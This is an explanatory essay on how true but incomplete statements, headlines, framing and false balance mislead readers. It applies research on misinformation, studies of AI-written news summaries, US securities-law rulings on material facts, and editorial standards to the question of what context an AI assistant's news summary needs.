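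Even the fire result is less clear than it looks. Without a correction, people who had read the direct statement blamed the flammable liquids more often than those who had read the hint, so there was more blame for a correction to reduce. Some groups also had as few as 11 people. Hints are probably harder to correct in some cases, but probably not in all.

If omissions work like hints, a missing fact does more harm when it leads readers to supply their own explanation. The direct version of the theft story also included a caveat, saying that the son "may have" taken the box. When a summary includes a detail only because it points to a suspect, it may be better to state the suspicion and its status openly, although a writer can have good legal and ethical reasons to leave out both the detail and the suspicion.

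### Headlines

A true headline can also mislead readers when the article below it supplies the context. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people complete articles under headlines that stressed a secondary point. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the first experiment, in which 51 students read articles on subjects such as burglary, where the rate had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Some saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and others saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up", both of which were true. The students who saw the misleading headline scored 46% on a quiz about the articles, compared with 58% for the others.

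The headlines affected these readers' memory more than their reasoning. According to a New Yorker passage quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers of the factual articles still drew sound inferences because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to correct their first impression. Ecker and colleagues did find effects on reasoning across the whole experiment, which presumably came from the opinion pieces they also tested. For those pieces, the headline had no effect on memory.

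In a second experiment, 47 students read made-up crime reports, each with a photograph of one of the people involved. They rated photographs of victims and others on the side of justice more negatively when the headline was about the perpetrator.

The opening sentence of an AI answer probably works much like a headline, so these results partly support Morgan Wack's doubts about a caveat in the sixth paragraph. They also suggest that late context has some value, since people who read to the end could often reason correctly about the facts. However, the students had the whole article and a researcher waiting to ask them about it. Someone glancing at an AI summary on a phone is less likely to reach the sixth paragraph.

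### True stories with a large audience

Every participant in a laboratory study sees the misleading statement, but outside the laboratory the harm also depends on how many people see it. Accurate stories from established news outlets can reach far more people than fabrications do. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated the effects of 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.

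They first measured how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated, in experiments with 18,725 participants altogether. They then used ratings from a separate group of people, together with machine learning, to predict the effect of the other links, and multiplied each effect by the number of views. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, from an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports the results:

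- Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. They lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user.
- Links that cast doubt on vaccines but carried no flag received hundreds of millions of views. They lowered it by an estimated 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much.

The flagged links were more persuasive per view. The difference in overall effect came almost entirely from audience size. One Chicago Tribune article had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. Its headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that US health authorities were investigating why.

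That headline includes the caveat that nobody had yet established the cause, but it lacks background. Suppose that in any two weeks one person in 10,000 dies of something unrelated to vaccines. Among 10 million newly vaccinated people, about 1,000 would die within two weeks of the injection even if the vaccine were harmless. A reader who doesn't think of this will assume, as Grice would predict, that the headline mentions the vaccine because the vaccine was relevant to the death.

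The 46-fold figure needs some care because it compares flagged falsehoods with all unflagged content that made vaccines look bad, which presumably includes some stories that described a real risk fairly. It also rests on predictions about what people intended to do. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* puts the number of people discouraged from getting vaccinated in the millions, but not everyone acts on an intention they report in a survey. Because the researchers tested existing headlines, the study can't show how much of the effect a sentence of background would have prevented. It does show that a headline's truth is a poor guide to its influence. An assistant that summarizes the Tribune's story for a large audience could mislead readers in the same way, even if everything it says is true.

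### Explanations and warning labels

The best evidence on whether context helps comes from research on social media posts. For *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw the posts alone. A second group saw warning labels from experts on the misleading posts, a third saw warning labels from ordinary users, and a fourth saw notes explaining what was wrong with each one. The notes came from X's Community Notes, where users with differing views had already rated them helpful.

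Participants rated how misleading each post was, and those who saw fact-checks also rated how much they trusted the fact-checks. The table shows both ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, with effects measured relative to the group that saw no fact-checks.

| Added to misleading posts | Trust in the fact-check | Misleading posts: rise in "misleading" rating | Other posts: fall in "misleading" rating | Overall gain in telling them apart |
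|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert label | 59 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| User label | 57 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Explanatory note | 63 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

People trusted the explanatory notes more than the bare labels, and were better at recognising misleading posts with the notes. They trusted the users' label slightly less than the experts' label, so the notes' advantage probably comes from the explanation and not from who wrote it. But when people had to tell misleading posts from other posts, the notes' lead over expert labels was too small to rule out chance.

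This is because labels also changed how people saw the posts *without* labels. Participants seem to have assumed that a post without a warning was fine. They were right in the experiment, because every misleading post had a warning, but the same assumption would mislead people on a real platform, where most misleading posts never get one. An assistant that adds caveats to only some claims could cause a similar problem, since readers may take the other claims as settled. Explanations had less of this side effect than labels, perhaps because readers can see that a specific objection applies only to that post.

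Explanations also raised trust more among some people than others. Participants who said they rarely relied on fact-checks trusted the notes no more than the expert labels. When a misleading post agreed with a participant's politics, replacing the expert label with a note raised trust by 6.4 points among Biden supporters and 2.3 points among Trump supporters.

In another experiment with 675 people, Drolsbach and colleagues compared the notes alone with notes that also carried an explicit warning. The warning made people slightly better at telling the posts apart, by 1.7 points, and did not change average trust. An assistant that has good evidence against a claim should therefore probably say that the claim is false or misleading and explain why. Meta AI's caveat about the invented *Le Point* story neither called the story false or misleading nor explained why it was.

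Some writers avoid repeating a false claim for fear of making it more familiar. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports three experiments, with 1,718 participants, that used claims people had never heard before and found substantial evidence against this kind of backfire. In the studies reviewed in *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, people even remembered the true details better and held more accurate beliefs when they saw the false headline again, clearly labelled as false, before reading the correction.

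Drolsbach's experiment doesn't settle whether people would trust an assistant less for admitting uncertainty. Participants rated their trust in notes that criticised someone else's post, whereas an assistant would be qualifying its own answer. Unlike note writers, an assistant can also put the missing fact in the original sentence, before the reader forms a false belief.

Researchers could test that option with the climate answer. One group would read ChatGPT's sentence, another the 20-word version that includes the 29, and a third ChatGPT's sentence with the 29 mentioned several paragraphs later. All three groups would then estimate how often climate change had worsened the disasters that scientists studied, or answer "can't tell", and rate how much they trusted the answer they had read.

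## What do studies of news framing show about choosing context?

Studies of news framing show that a writer's choice of context can change whom readers blame and what they want done, even when every version of the story is true. Adding background can therefore push readers in a political direction. Many researchers in this field doubt that any selection of facts is neutral. But an assistant can still avoid selections that leave readers with false beliefs.

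### Two summaries of one strike

Much of this research starts from the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition in *Framing* (1993). He wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. *Salient* here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol.

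Suppose that train drivers go on strike and two writers summarize the news:

- Summary A: "Train drivers walked out on Monday after rejecting a 4% pay rise, leaving 200,000 commuters without a service. Ministers are considering a law to keep some trains running during strikes."
- Summary B: "Train drivers walked out on Monday after their pay fell behind prices for a third year. The rail company, which paid its shareholders a record dividend in March, has refused independent arbitration."

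| Part of the frame | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Commuters have no trains | Drivers are getting poorer |
| Cause | Drivers turned down a pay rise | The company let pay fall behind prices |
| Moral judgement | Drivers are making the public suffer | The company puts shareholders before staff |
| Remedy | A minimum-service law | Arbitration |

Neither summary contains an opinion, but readers infer a moral judgement from the facts the writer put side by side, much as Grice's listeners infer what a speaker left unstated. Entman adds that writers may frame a story without realising it, that a frame need not have all four parts, and that it won't influence everyone. For example, a reader whose sister drives trains may still side with the drivers after reading Summary A.

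### The same facts in different words

In the best-known framing experiment, two groups read the same facts in different words and made different choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose Program A, the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

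Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by the way people value gains and losses. Each additional life saved adds a little less value than the one before, and each additional death adds a little less pain. The square root is one simple curve with this shape:

- **Lives saved:** a certain 200 is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-third chance of 600 is worth ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the certain option looks better.
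- **Deaths:** a certain 400 costs √400 = 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 costs ⅔ × √600 ≈ 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

(Their full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this example takes at face value.)

Researchers call this *equivalence framing*, because a reader can turn one version into the other by subtracting from 600. This works only if readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean exactly 200. Some might take it to mean at least 200, and then the two versions would differ in content.

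*Emphasis framing* gives readers different facts or considerations. Entman cites survey research by Paul Sniderman and colleagues in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The strike summaries also differ in emphasis. Readers can't calculate the dividend from the figures in Summary A, just as they couldn't work out from "25 of 219" that scientists had studied only 29 disasters.

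Only emphasis framing involves omission, although Entman uses the disease problem to illustrate omission too. Still, the disease problem suggests that giving people complete facts may not remove the effects of framing. Both groups had all the numbers they needed, but most people in each group preferred the option that most people in the other rejected.

### One case or the whole trend

Reporters often have to choose between describing one person's experience and describing a wider trend. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested how this choice affects blame by showing people different television news stories on the same subject. An *episodic* story about poverty followed a person or family in hardship. A *thematic* story covered poverty in general, and Iyengar edited out all shots of individual poor people.

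Viewers of the episodic stories tended to hold poor people responsible for their own poverty, while viewers of the thematic ones tended to blame society. Iyengar (1996) argues in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television's reliance on single cases therefore draws attention away from what political leaders do or fail to do.

If that is right, the choice to include or omit background isn't politically neutral. A thematic story consists largely of background, such as how many people are out of work and what the government has done about it. An assistant that always added such facts to reports of individual hardship would tend to shift blame from individuals to society, which some readers would welcome and others would call a left-wing slant. Always leaving them out would tend to shift blame toward individuals.

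The evidence is more mixed than this summary suggests. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, point out that Iyengar used real television stories, so the two versions differed in much more than whether they featured a person. His results also varied a good deal between issues. For example, viewers were less likely to blame individuals for poverty after seeing a story about an unemployed white man.

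Experiments on charity seem to point the other way. Researchers changed only whether a text described "dozens of women" or "Jill", and people favoured giving more help to the named person. Ostfeld and Mutz suspected that the effect depends on how much the audience has in common with that person. They tested this on a representative sample of white Americans, using news stories about immigration. Naming a specific victim who was very similar to them made people more supportive of policies that would help, and naming one who was not made them less supportive.

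A summary of a rail strike that opens with one driver's unpaid bills could win sympathy from some readers and lose it from others. A caveat may not undo the effect. In research that Ostfeld and Mutz review, vivid examples still influenced people who had also seen the overall figures, and even people who were told the examples were unusual. An assistant with room for either a typical figure or a striking case should probably choose the figure, because a phrase such as "in an extreme case" may not put the story in proportion.

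### Both sides of an unequal argument

Including the other side is a common remedy for one-sided framing, but Entman thought that reporters often do it badly. They follow the rules of objectivity and include a few opposing facts, but the story's main frame still determines what most readers take away. He wanted journalists to make two or more interpretations equally easy for an inattentive reader to notice.

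Coverage that includes two sides can also leave out a third. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Entman writes, American coverage reported a real debate over whether to go to war at once or to impose sanctions first and probably go to war later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly part of that debate, because American political leaders weren't arguing for it. An assistant that looks for "both sides" in such coverage will find those two and may not look for others.

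Equal prominence causes a different problem when one side has much better evidence. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading US newspapers: the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. They sampled roughly every sixth news article, 636 in all, and classified those that discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming.

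| Treatment of the human contribution | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 179 | 53% |
| Both views, with emphasis on the human contribution | 120 | 35% |
| Both views, with emphasis on doubts about it | 21 | 6% |
| Only the view that humans contribute | 20 | 6% |

By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had concluded that humans were affecting the climate. More than half the articles therefore had *false balance*. In 1988 and 1989, most coverage had stressed the human contribution. This changed around 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics gained attention. Government officials also replaced scientists as the newspapers' most cited sources.

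The IPCC became more confident over the period, so an evenly balanced article was easier to justify in 1990 than in 2002. Boykoff and Boykoff also studied articles, not readers, and their sample ends in 2002, so their figures can't show how many people the coverage misled or how newspapers treat the subject today.

They applied the same method to 367 articles about how to respond to climate change, and found that 287 (78%) gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They again considered this biased, because scientists had called for immediate action. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that false balance was a problem in coverage of the science but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The objection seems right. Evidence can show that emissions warm the planet, but a decision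 about mandatory cuts also depends on who should pay and how much risk people will accept. A reporter can give several policies equal space without misrepresenting anything, but giving equal space to a false claim about what a policy would cost does misrepresent the facts.

Of the articles in the table, Boykoff and Boykoff considered the 35% that reported both views and emphasised the human contribution closest to the science. World Weather Attribution likewise mentioned El Niño but stressed climate change. Such wording lets readers know that a disagreement or a rival cause exists without suggesting that the evidence is evenly split. But if people respond to opposing quotes as they do to vivid examples, a short note on the evidence may not fully counter a memorable quote from the weaker side.

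All four newspapers would appear on most lists of reliable sources, but an assistant that had given each view on the human contribution as much space as they did would have reproduced their false balance. To give views due weight, an assistant therefore has to choose carefully which sources to count on each question.

### Framing in summaries that models write

Researchers have begun to measure framing in summaries written by language models. They disagree about what to measure, and their results depend heavily on what they compare the summaries with.

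Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared 27 models' summaries of BBC articles with human-written ones. In one example, the human summary reported that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. One model's summary instead described "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". The model's version is more dramatic and omits the news, which was the kinds of meat being sold.

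Three OpenAI models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries was framed, meaning that it encouraged a particular interpretation. An expert then labelled 320 of them, consulting a second expert on doubtful cases. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" votes and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the results. If the models call a share *p* of a system's summaries framed, its corrected rate is:

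0.778*p* + 0.163(1 − *p*) = 0.163 + 0.615*p*

Scores therefore range from 16% for a system with no "framed" votes to 78% for a system with only "framed" votes. The correction shrinks differences between systems, so a gap of 10 points in the votes becomes a gap of about 6 points in the scores.

People framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Nearly all the most capable models exceeded the human rate for politics, and many did for health and science. Models fine-tuned on BBC summaries framed 8 to 19 percentage points less often than their base versions. This is encouraging for training, although some weak models probably scored low because they wrote too poorly to convey any frame. The experts checked only summaries by models, so the correction may not be right for those by people. The capable models in the study, such as GPT-4, are also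 now old.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured changes in tone. They had four small or older models summarize 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN, and another model classified each interview and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases. Most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

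Tone is an imperfect guide to framing in Entman's sense. Both strike summaries would probably count as negative, yet they blame opposite sides. Calm wording doesn't guarantee a fair selection of facts either. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of 63,926 Chinese headlines on a five-level scale, from objective description to several kinds of manipulation at once. The top two levels accounted for 17.2% of headlines from the regional site Jingchu Net and 6.8% of those from Xinhua, China's state news agency. But the scale mostly picks up alarming or suspenseful presentation, so a state agency can score low on it and still leave out inconvenient facts.

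In the largest recent study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets and had the assistants in Chrome (Gemini), Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet summarize each one. A language model then rated the slant of the articles and the summaries. The summaries were less slanted than the originals for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and 95% of neutral articles received neutral summaries. The assistants also toned down the anger in more than half of the articles that expressed it.

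This is consistent with Pastorino and Moosavi's finding that capable models frame more than people do, because a summary can be less slanted than a full article and still more framed than a sentence by a BBC journalist. But the assistants treated some kinds of slant differently from others.

| Stance of the article | Articles | Share that received a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 35% |
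| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 23% |

The summaries dropped praise for Republicans nearly twice as often as criticism of them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may be because journalists express praise and criticism differently. For instance, a summarizer can easily leave out an admiring adjective, but if the criticism comes from reporting a court ruling, the summary has to include the ruling to cover the story. The pattern alone therefore doesn't prove that the assistants favour Democrats.

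A more neutral rating also doesn't show that a summary is better. A model can make a critical article sound neutral by removing loaded words or by removing the evidence for the criticism, and the rating could improve in both cases. Copilot in Edge softened right-leaning articles most often (53%, compared with 28% for Chrome and 19% for Comet). Copilot also left out the most context in the broadcasters' 2025 study. The two studies set different tasks, so this may be a coincidence, but it is worth checking whether Copilot's summaries sound neutral partly because they omit more.

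The accuracy scores in Xia's study have a related weakness. On average, the source article supported 83% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The researchers could not verify the remaining 15% or so from the article, including context the assistant had added. Suppose an article gives the prescription charge in England but doesn't mention Scotland, and a summary correctly adds that prescriptions are free in Scotland. That sentence is useful, but it lowers the summary's score. Training a model on such scores would discourage it from supplying background.

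Assistants usually combine several articles, so they have to choose how much to use from each. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 openly available models summarise sets of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles about the same events. The models tended to underrepresent centrist views, and medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest. Instructions to be fair helped some models more than others. The summaries also described people and organisations more or less favourably than the articles did, and none of the methods the researchers tried reliably fixed this.

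Two of Huang's measures usually conflict. *Equal fairness* favours summaries that give left, centre and right equal shares, while *ratio fairness* favours shares that match the input. If three of five articles are left-wing, one is centrist and one is right-wing, equal fairness calls for a third each and ratio fairness for 60%, 20% and 20%. Neither measure takes account of the evidence. Applied to views about the cause of global warming in the newspapers that Boykoff and Boykoff studied, both would have favoured something close to false balance. Equal fairness would have done so by definition, and ratio fairness because the newspapers had mostly given the two views equal attention.

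### Can any selection be neutral?

Researchers who study omission always need a fuller account of the facts, which framing researchers often don't have. In the land sale described earlier, the researchers knew that the buyer planned a commercial development, so they could mark the owner's belief as wrong. In his framing research, Iyengar could measure whom viewers blamed for poverty, but he had no correct answer to compare their views with.

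Many framing researchers go further and hold that no neutral account exists. *Framing Theory*, an introduction to the idea for journalism students, compares a reporter to someone deciding where to put a camera. Every position shows some things and hides others, and reporters must also connect the facts they gather, which always involves interpretation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A summary has to leave out most of what happened.
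2. To decide what to leave out, the writer needs some idea of what matters.
3. People who disagree about an event often disagree about what matters in it.
4. So any selection will suit some of them better than others.

Adding facts doesn't solve the problem, because the writer has to select those too. A vote can't solve it either. Entman notes that when an issue is framed in different ways, people would have to agree on which frame was the most accurate, fair and complete before they could identify the public's "real" opinion.

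The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that all selections are equally good. Suppose that prices rose by 6% in the year before the rail strike. Someone who reads only Summary A will probably think that the 4% offer would have made the drivers better off, when it would have left them poorer in real terms. Someone who reads only Summary B may think that the company offered nothing. Both beliefs contradict facts that neither the union nor the company disputes. A researcher could detect these beliefs with the kind of question described earlier, which lets readers answer "can't tell".

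Either writer could correct the mistake and keep the same frame. Summary A could begin, "Train drivers walked out on Monday after rejecting a 4% pay rise, with inflation at 6%." Summary B could begin, "Train drivers walked out on Monday after rejecting a 4% offer that would have left their pay behind prices for a fourth year." The rest of A would still be about commuters and the rest of B about the company. Readers of the two summaries would probably still sympathise with different sides, but neither group would be wrong about the offer.

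Boykoff and Boykoff rely on a similar distinction. They quote the sociologist Herbert Gans, who thought that news could never be completely free of distortion but that people could still judge distortion against a standard. Boykoff and Boykoff used the scientific consensus as their standard. For the strike, the standard could be the facts that both sides accept.

A critic could reply that choosing which beliefs to test, such as beliefs about pay rather than stranded commuters, is also framing. The user's question partly determines that choice. Someone who asks why the drivers are striking needs to know the pay offer and the inflation rate, while someone who asks how bad the disruption is needs to know how many commuters are stranded. "What's going on with the trains?" leaves the choice much more open, and a summary that answers it without causing any false beliefs could still favor either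 side.

The two sides may not agree on the facts, either. If one price index had risen by 3% and another by 6%, the company would cite the lower figure to argue that its offer was a pay rise after inflation, and the union would cite the higher one to argue that it was a cut. A summary that gave only one figure would be accurate but misleading. Readers would need to know that whether the offer is a rise or a cut depends on the index used.

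## Which background, caveats and competing accounts must a summary include?

A summary must include whatever keeps its statements from misleading readers on the question they asked, and it should give rival accounts space in proportion to the evidence for them. Several existing standards contain parts of this rule: decades of American court rulings on which facts a company may not leave out, the EBU's checklist for AI assistants, and Wikipedia's policy on dividing space between opposing views. None covers what to choose when there is room for only a few sentences.

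### Material facts in company law

US law forbids companies to mislead shareholders by leaving out a "material" fact. The standard definition of "material" comes from the Supreme Court case *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries and then arranged to take over the rest. The two companies recommended the deal to TSC's shareholders in a *proxy statement*, the document shareholders read before a vote. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement had left out several facts.

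A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this too broad, partly because managers who feared a lawsuit over every small omission might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The fact has to carry real weight in the decision, even if it wouldn't change anyone's vote. By that standard, the missing 29 in ChatGPT's climate answer is material even for a reader who would have worried about climate change either way.

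"Total mix" means that judges weigh an omission against everything the document did disclose. The proxy statement didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it stated prominently that National owned 34% of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10%, and that National had nominated five of the ten directors. Shareholders who read this already knew National had influence, so the chairmanship might have added little. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the document would have been misleading if it had left out the 34% stake and the five nominations, whether or not National controlled TSC.

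An extra fact may also need a caveat. TSC and National had both told regulators that National "may be deemed" TSC's parent company, but it was unclear whether National controlled TSC. If the proxy statement had included that admission, it would have needed a disclaimer too, and shareholders would have learned little new from the two together. In a short news summary, adding a fact likewise means making room for the words that keep it from misleading readers.

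The hardest omission to judge concerned the price. According to the proxy statement, an investment bank considered the deal fair, partly because TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market value of their shares. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. These traded at $5.25 each, but the bank had valued them at about $3.50, and the document didn't mention this. The owner of an ordinary TSC share, worth $13.25 at the time, would receive $8.31 in National's preferred stock plus one and a half warrants:

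- **With warrants at $5.25:** $8.31 + 1.5 × $5.25 ≈ $16.19, a premium of 22%
- **With warrants at $3.50:** $8.31 + 1.5 × $3.50 = $13.56, a premium of 2%

The lower court concluded that the companies had published the good news and left out the bad. The U.S. Supreme Court was less sure, since at the share prices of early October, when the companies had set the terms, the premium was 14% even with the cheaper warrants. The Court left it to a trial to decide whether shareholders would have miscalculated and whether the difference mattered, because materiality depends on "delicate assessments of the inferences" that a reasonable shareholder would draw. Materiality in news also depends on readers' inferences. Anyone can check how many disasters the climate scientists studied, but calling that number material means predicting what readers will infer without it.

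### Facts that are still uncertain

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide when an uncertain event becomes material. The company Basic had discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering for about two years while publicly denying the talks three times. The merger paid $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold their stock earlier sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the companies agree on the price and structure of the deal.

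The court rejected this cut-off and held that materiality depends on how probable the event is and how large its effect would be. Suppose Basic's stock had been trading at $20 (an invented price) and the merger had a one-in-five chance of going through. The expected gain would have been 0.2 × ($46 − $20) = $5.20 a share, about a quarter of the price. Someone about to sell would want to know about the possible merger, even though it would probably fail.

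The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the cut-off, whose supporters worried that news of early merger talks would give investors false hope. It quoted another judge's reply that this assumes investors are "nitwits" who can't understand that mergers are risky until they close. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* explains that the Court also refused to use statistical significance as a cut-off in 2011, when a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm from its product were immaterial unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk.

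These rulings support reporting an uncertain fact along with its status, instead of waiting for confirmation. But multiplying probability by magnitude could let almost any rumour into a summary if it was alarming enough. A 1% chance that a factory fire had released nerve gas would outrank most of what reporters actually knew about the fire. In Basic's case, the company knew the meetings had taken place, so only their outcome was uncertain. An assistant that finds a rumour often can't tell whether it has any basis. It should therefore look for an identifiable source with some way of knowing before it weighs how serious the claim is.

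In Basic's case, a lower court had held that the merger talks became material once the company denied them. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because a false statement about something insignificant is still insignificant. Similarly, a minister's denial of a rumour isn't reason alone to include the rumour in a summary.

### Half-truths and silence

The law treats some omissions more strictly than others. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored large amounts of a high-sulphur fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel that ruled out most uses of this oil from 2020, but Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When the company announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, its share price fell by about 41%.

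The court held that the main rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure omissions, though it didn't decide which Macquarie had made. A child who eats a whole cake and never mentions it has made a pure omission, but if he tells his parents that he "had dessert", he has told a half-truth. This distinction is close to the one between leaving readers uninformed and leaving them with a false belief.

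A writer can therefore fix a half-truth by either adding the missing fact or removing the statement that needs it. The climate answer, for example, could leave out the figure 219 and say "Climate change intensified 25 of the 29 extreme weather events from 2024 that scientists studied in depth." That takes 17 words, three fewer than the version that gives all the numbers. But readers can then no longer see how many events went unstudied, and may take 86% as the figure for the whole year.

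An assistant's omissions are rarely "pure omissions", which the U.S. Supreme Court defined as silence in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. Someone who has asked a question will usually read meaning into what the answer leaves out, as Grice's account predicts.

### Where the comparison with news fails

It's harder to say what a reasonable reader would consider important in the news than in a merger, where shareholders all want roughly the same thing, a good price. People who ask about the news have no common decision to make. After the earthquake in Myanmar, someone with relatives there and someone writing a school essay might have asked the same question about the death toll for very different reasons. The wording of the question is often the only clue to what the reader needs.

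Courts can also expect more patience from shareholders than an assistant can expect from its users. In TSC's case, the proxy statement listed the market prices four pages after the remark about a substantial premium, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to assume that shareholders would look only at the "bottom line". The total mix of information included the whole document. Many people who use an AI assistant do look only at the bottom line, so their total mix is often just the few sentences on the screen, and the assistant can't count on a linked article to supply a missing caveat.

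Another difference is who holds the missing facts. A company's managers control what goes into a proxy statement, which is one reason the court resolved doubts in favour of shareholders. An assistant may never have retrieved a fact its answer needed, and in breaking news even people at the scene may not know it yet. An assistant also has only seconds to decide what to include, whereas judges have years to hear witnesses on both sides.

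### The broadcasters' checklist

The EBU's toolkit comes closer to the problem because its authors wrote it for AI answers about news. Its definition of context covers opinions and views as well as facts. A good answer, according to its checklist:

- gives the facts and opinions that make it informative and not misleading;
- provides context at the right level of detail;
- conveys the appropriate uncertainty about each claim;
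- describes the substance of each opinion accurately;
- explains the key people, organisations and ideas.

The toolkit then divides failures into three types.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The answer omits facts and becomes inaccurate or misleading | Copilot's answer about the Bayesian left out the diver's death |
| Missing viewpoint | The answer omits an important view, or hides how strong the opposing views are | Perplexity explained why Ukraine can't join NATO by mixing claims from both sides of the war without making clear whose they were |
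| Irrelevant matter | The answer addresses another topic | Asked by the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne why East Germans vote for the AfD, a far-right party, ChatGPT supplied a guide to restaurants in Kyiv |

A summary that includes both sides of a dispute also needs at least a few words attributing each account. In the NATO example, Perplexity gave one claim that Ukraine couldn't join during a war, and another that its possible membership was a reason for Russia's invasion. Without a name attached to each claim, readers can't tell one side's argument from an established fact.

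The toolkit also lists some omissions of important context outside its section on context. When the BBC asked why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, Perplexity quoted someone it called a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance. The toolkit classifies this as a misleading attribution of a quote, but the answer also omits a caveat about the source. The EBU acknowledges that its categories overlap, and a grader who counted only the errors filed under "context" would miss this one.

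The checklist doesn't rank its requirements, so an answer can explain every organisation it mentions and have no room left for the fact that would correct a false belief. The toolkit describes irrelevant material as especially bad when something essential is left out, which suggests that correcting false beliefs should come first. It leaves the harder choice between two relevant facts to the writer.

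### Dividing space between rival accounts

Wikipedia's policy on neutrality is the best-known rule for deciding how much room each side gets. Editors who follow it consult a range of reliable sources, represent their contents "fairly, proportionately", and include every verifiable view with enough support to deserve space. They attribute opinions to the people who hold them, or describe them as widespread where justified, rather than stating them in Wikipedia's own voice. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) describes how writers read the policy and tried to follow it when writing a language model's training examples.

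The policy wasn't always about proportion. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger contrasts the current wording with his draft from January 2002, under which an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". An assistant that followed the older rule couldn't say that Russia shelled the monastery in Kyiv as long as Russian officials blamed Ukraine. The current rule avoids this problem but gives a lot of power to whoever decides which sources are reliable.

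Proportion is also hard to apply to breaking news. Twenty reliable outlets may report that a missile caused an explosion, but if they all got this from the same ministry, the claim has only one source. An assistant that counts articles will favour whichever side briefs reporters first. It should instead count independent grounds for believing each account, which may require checking whether several articles rely on the same press release.

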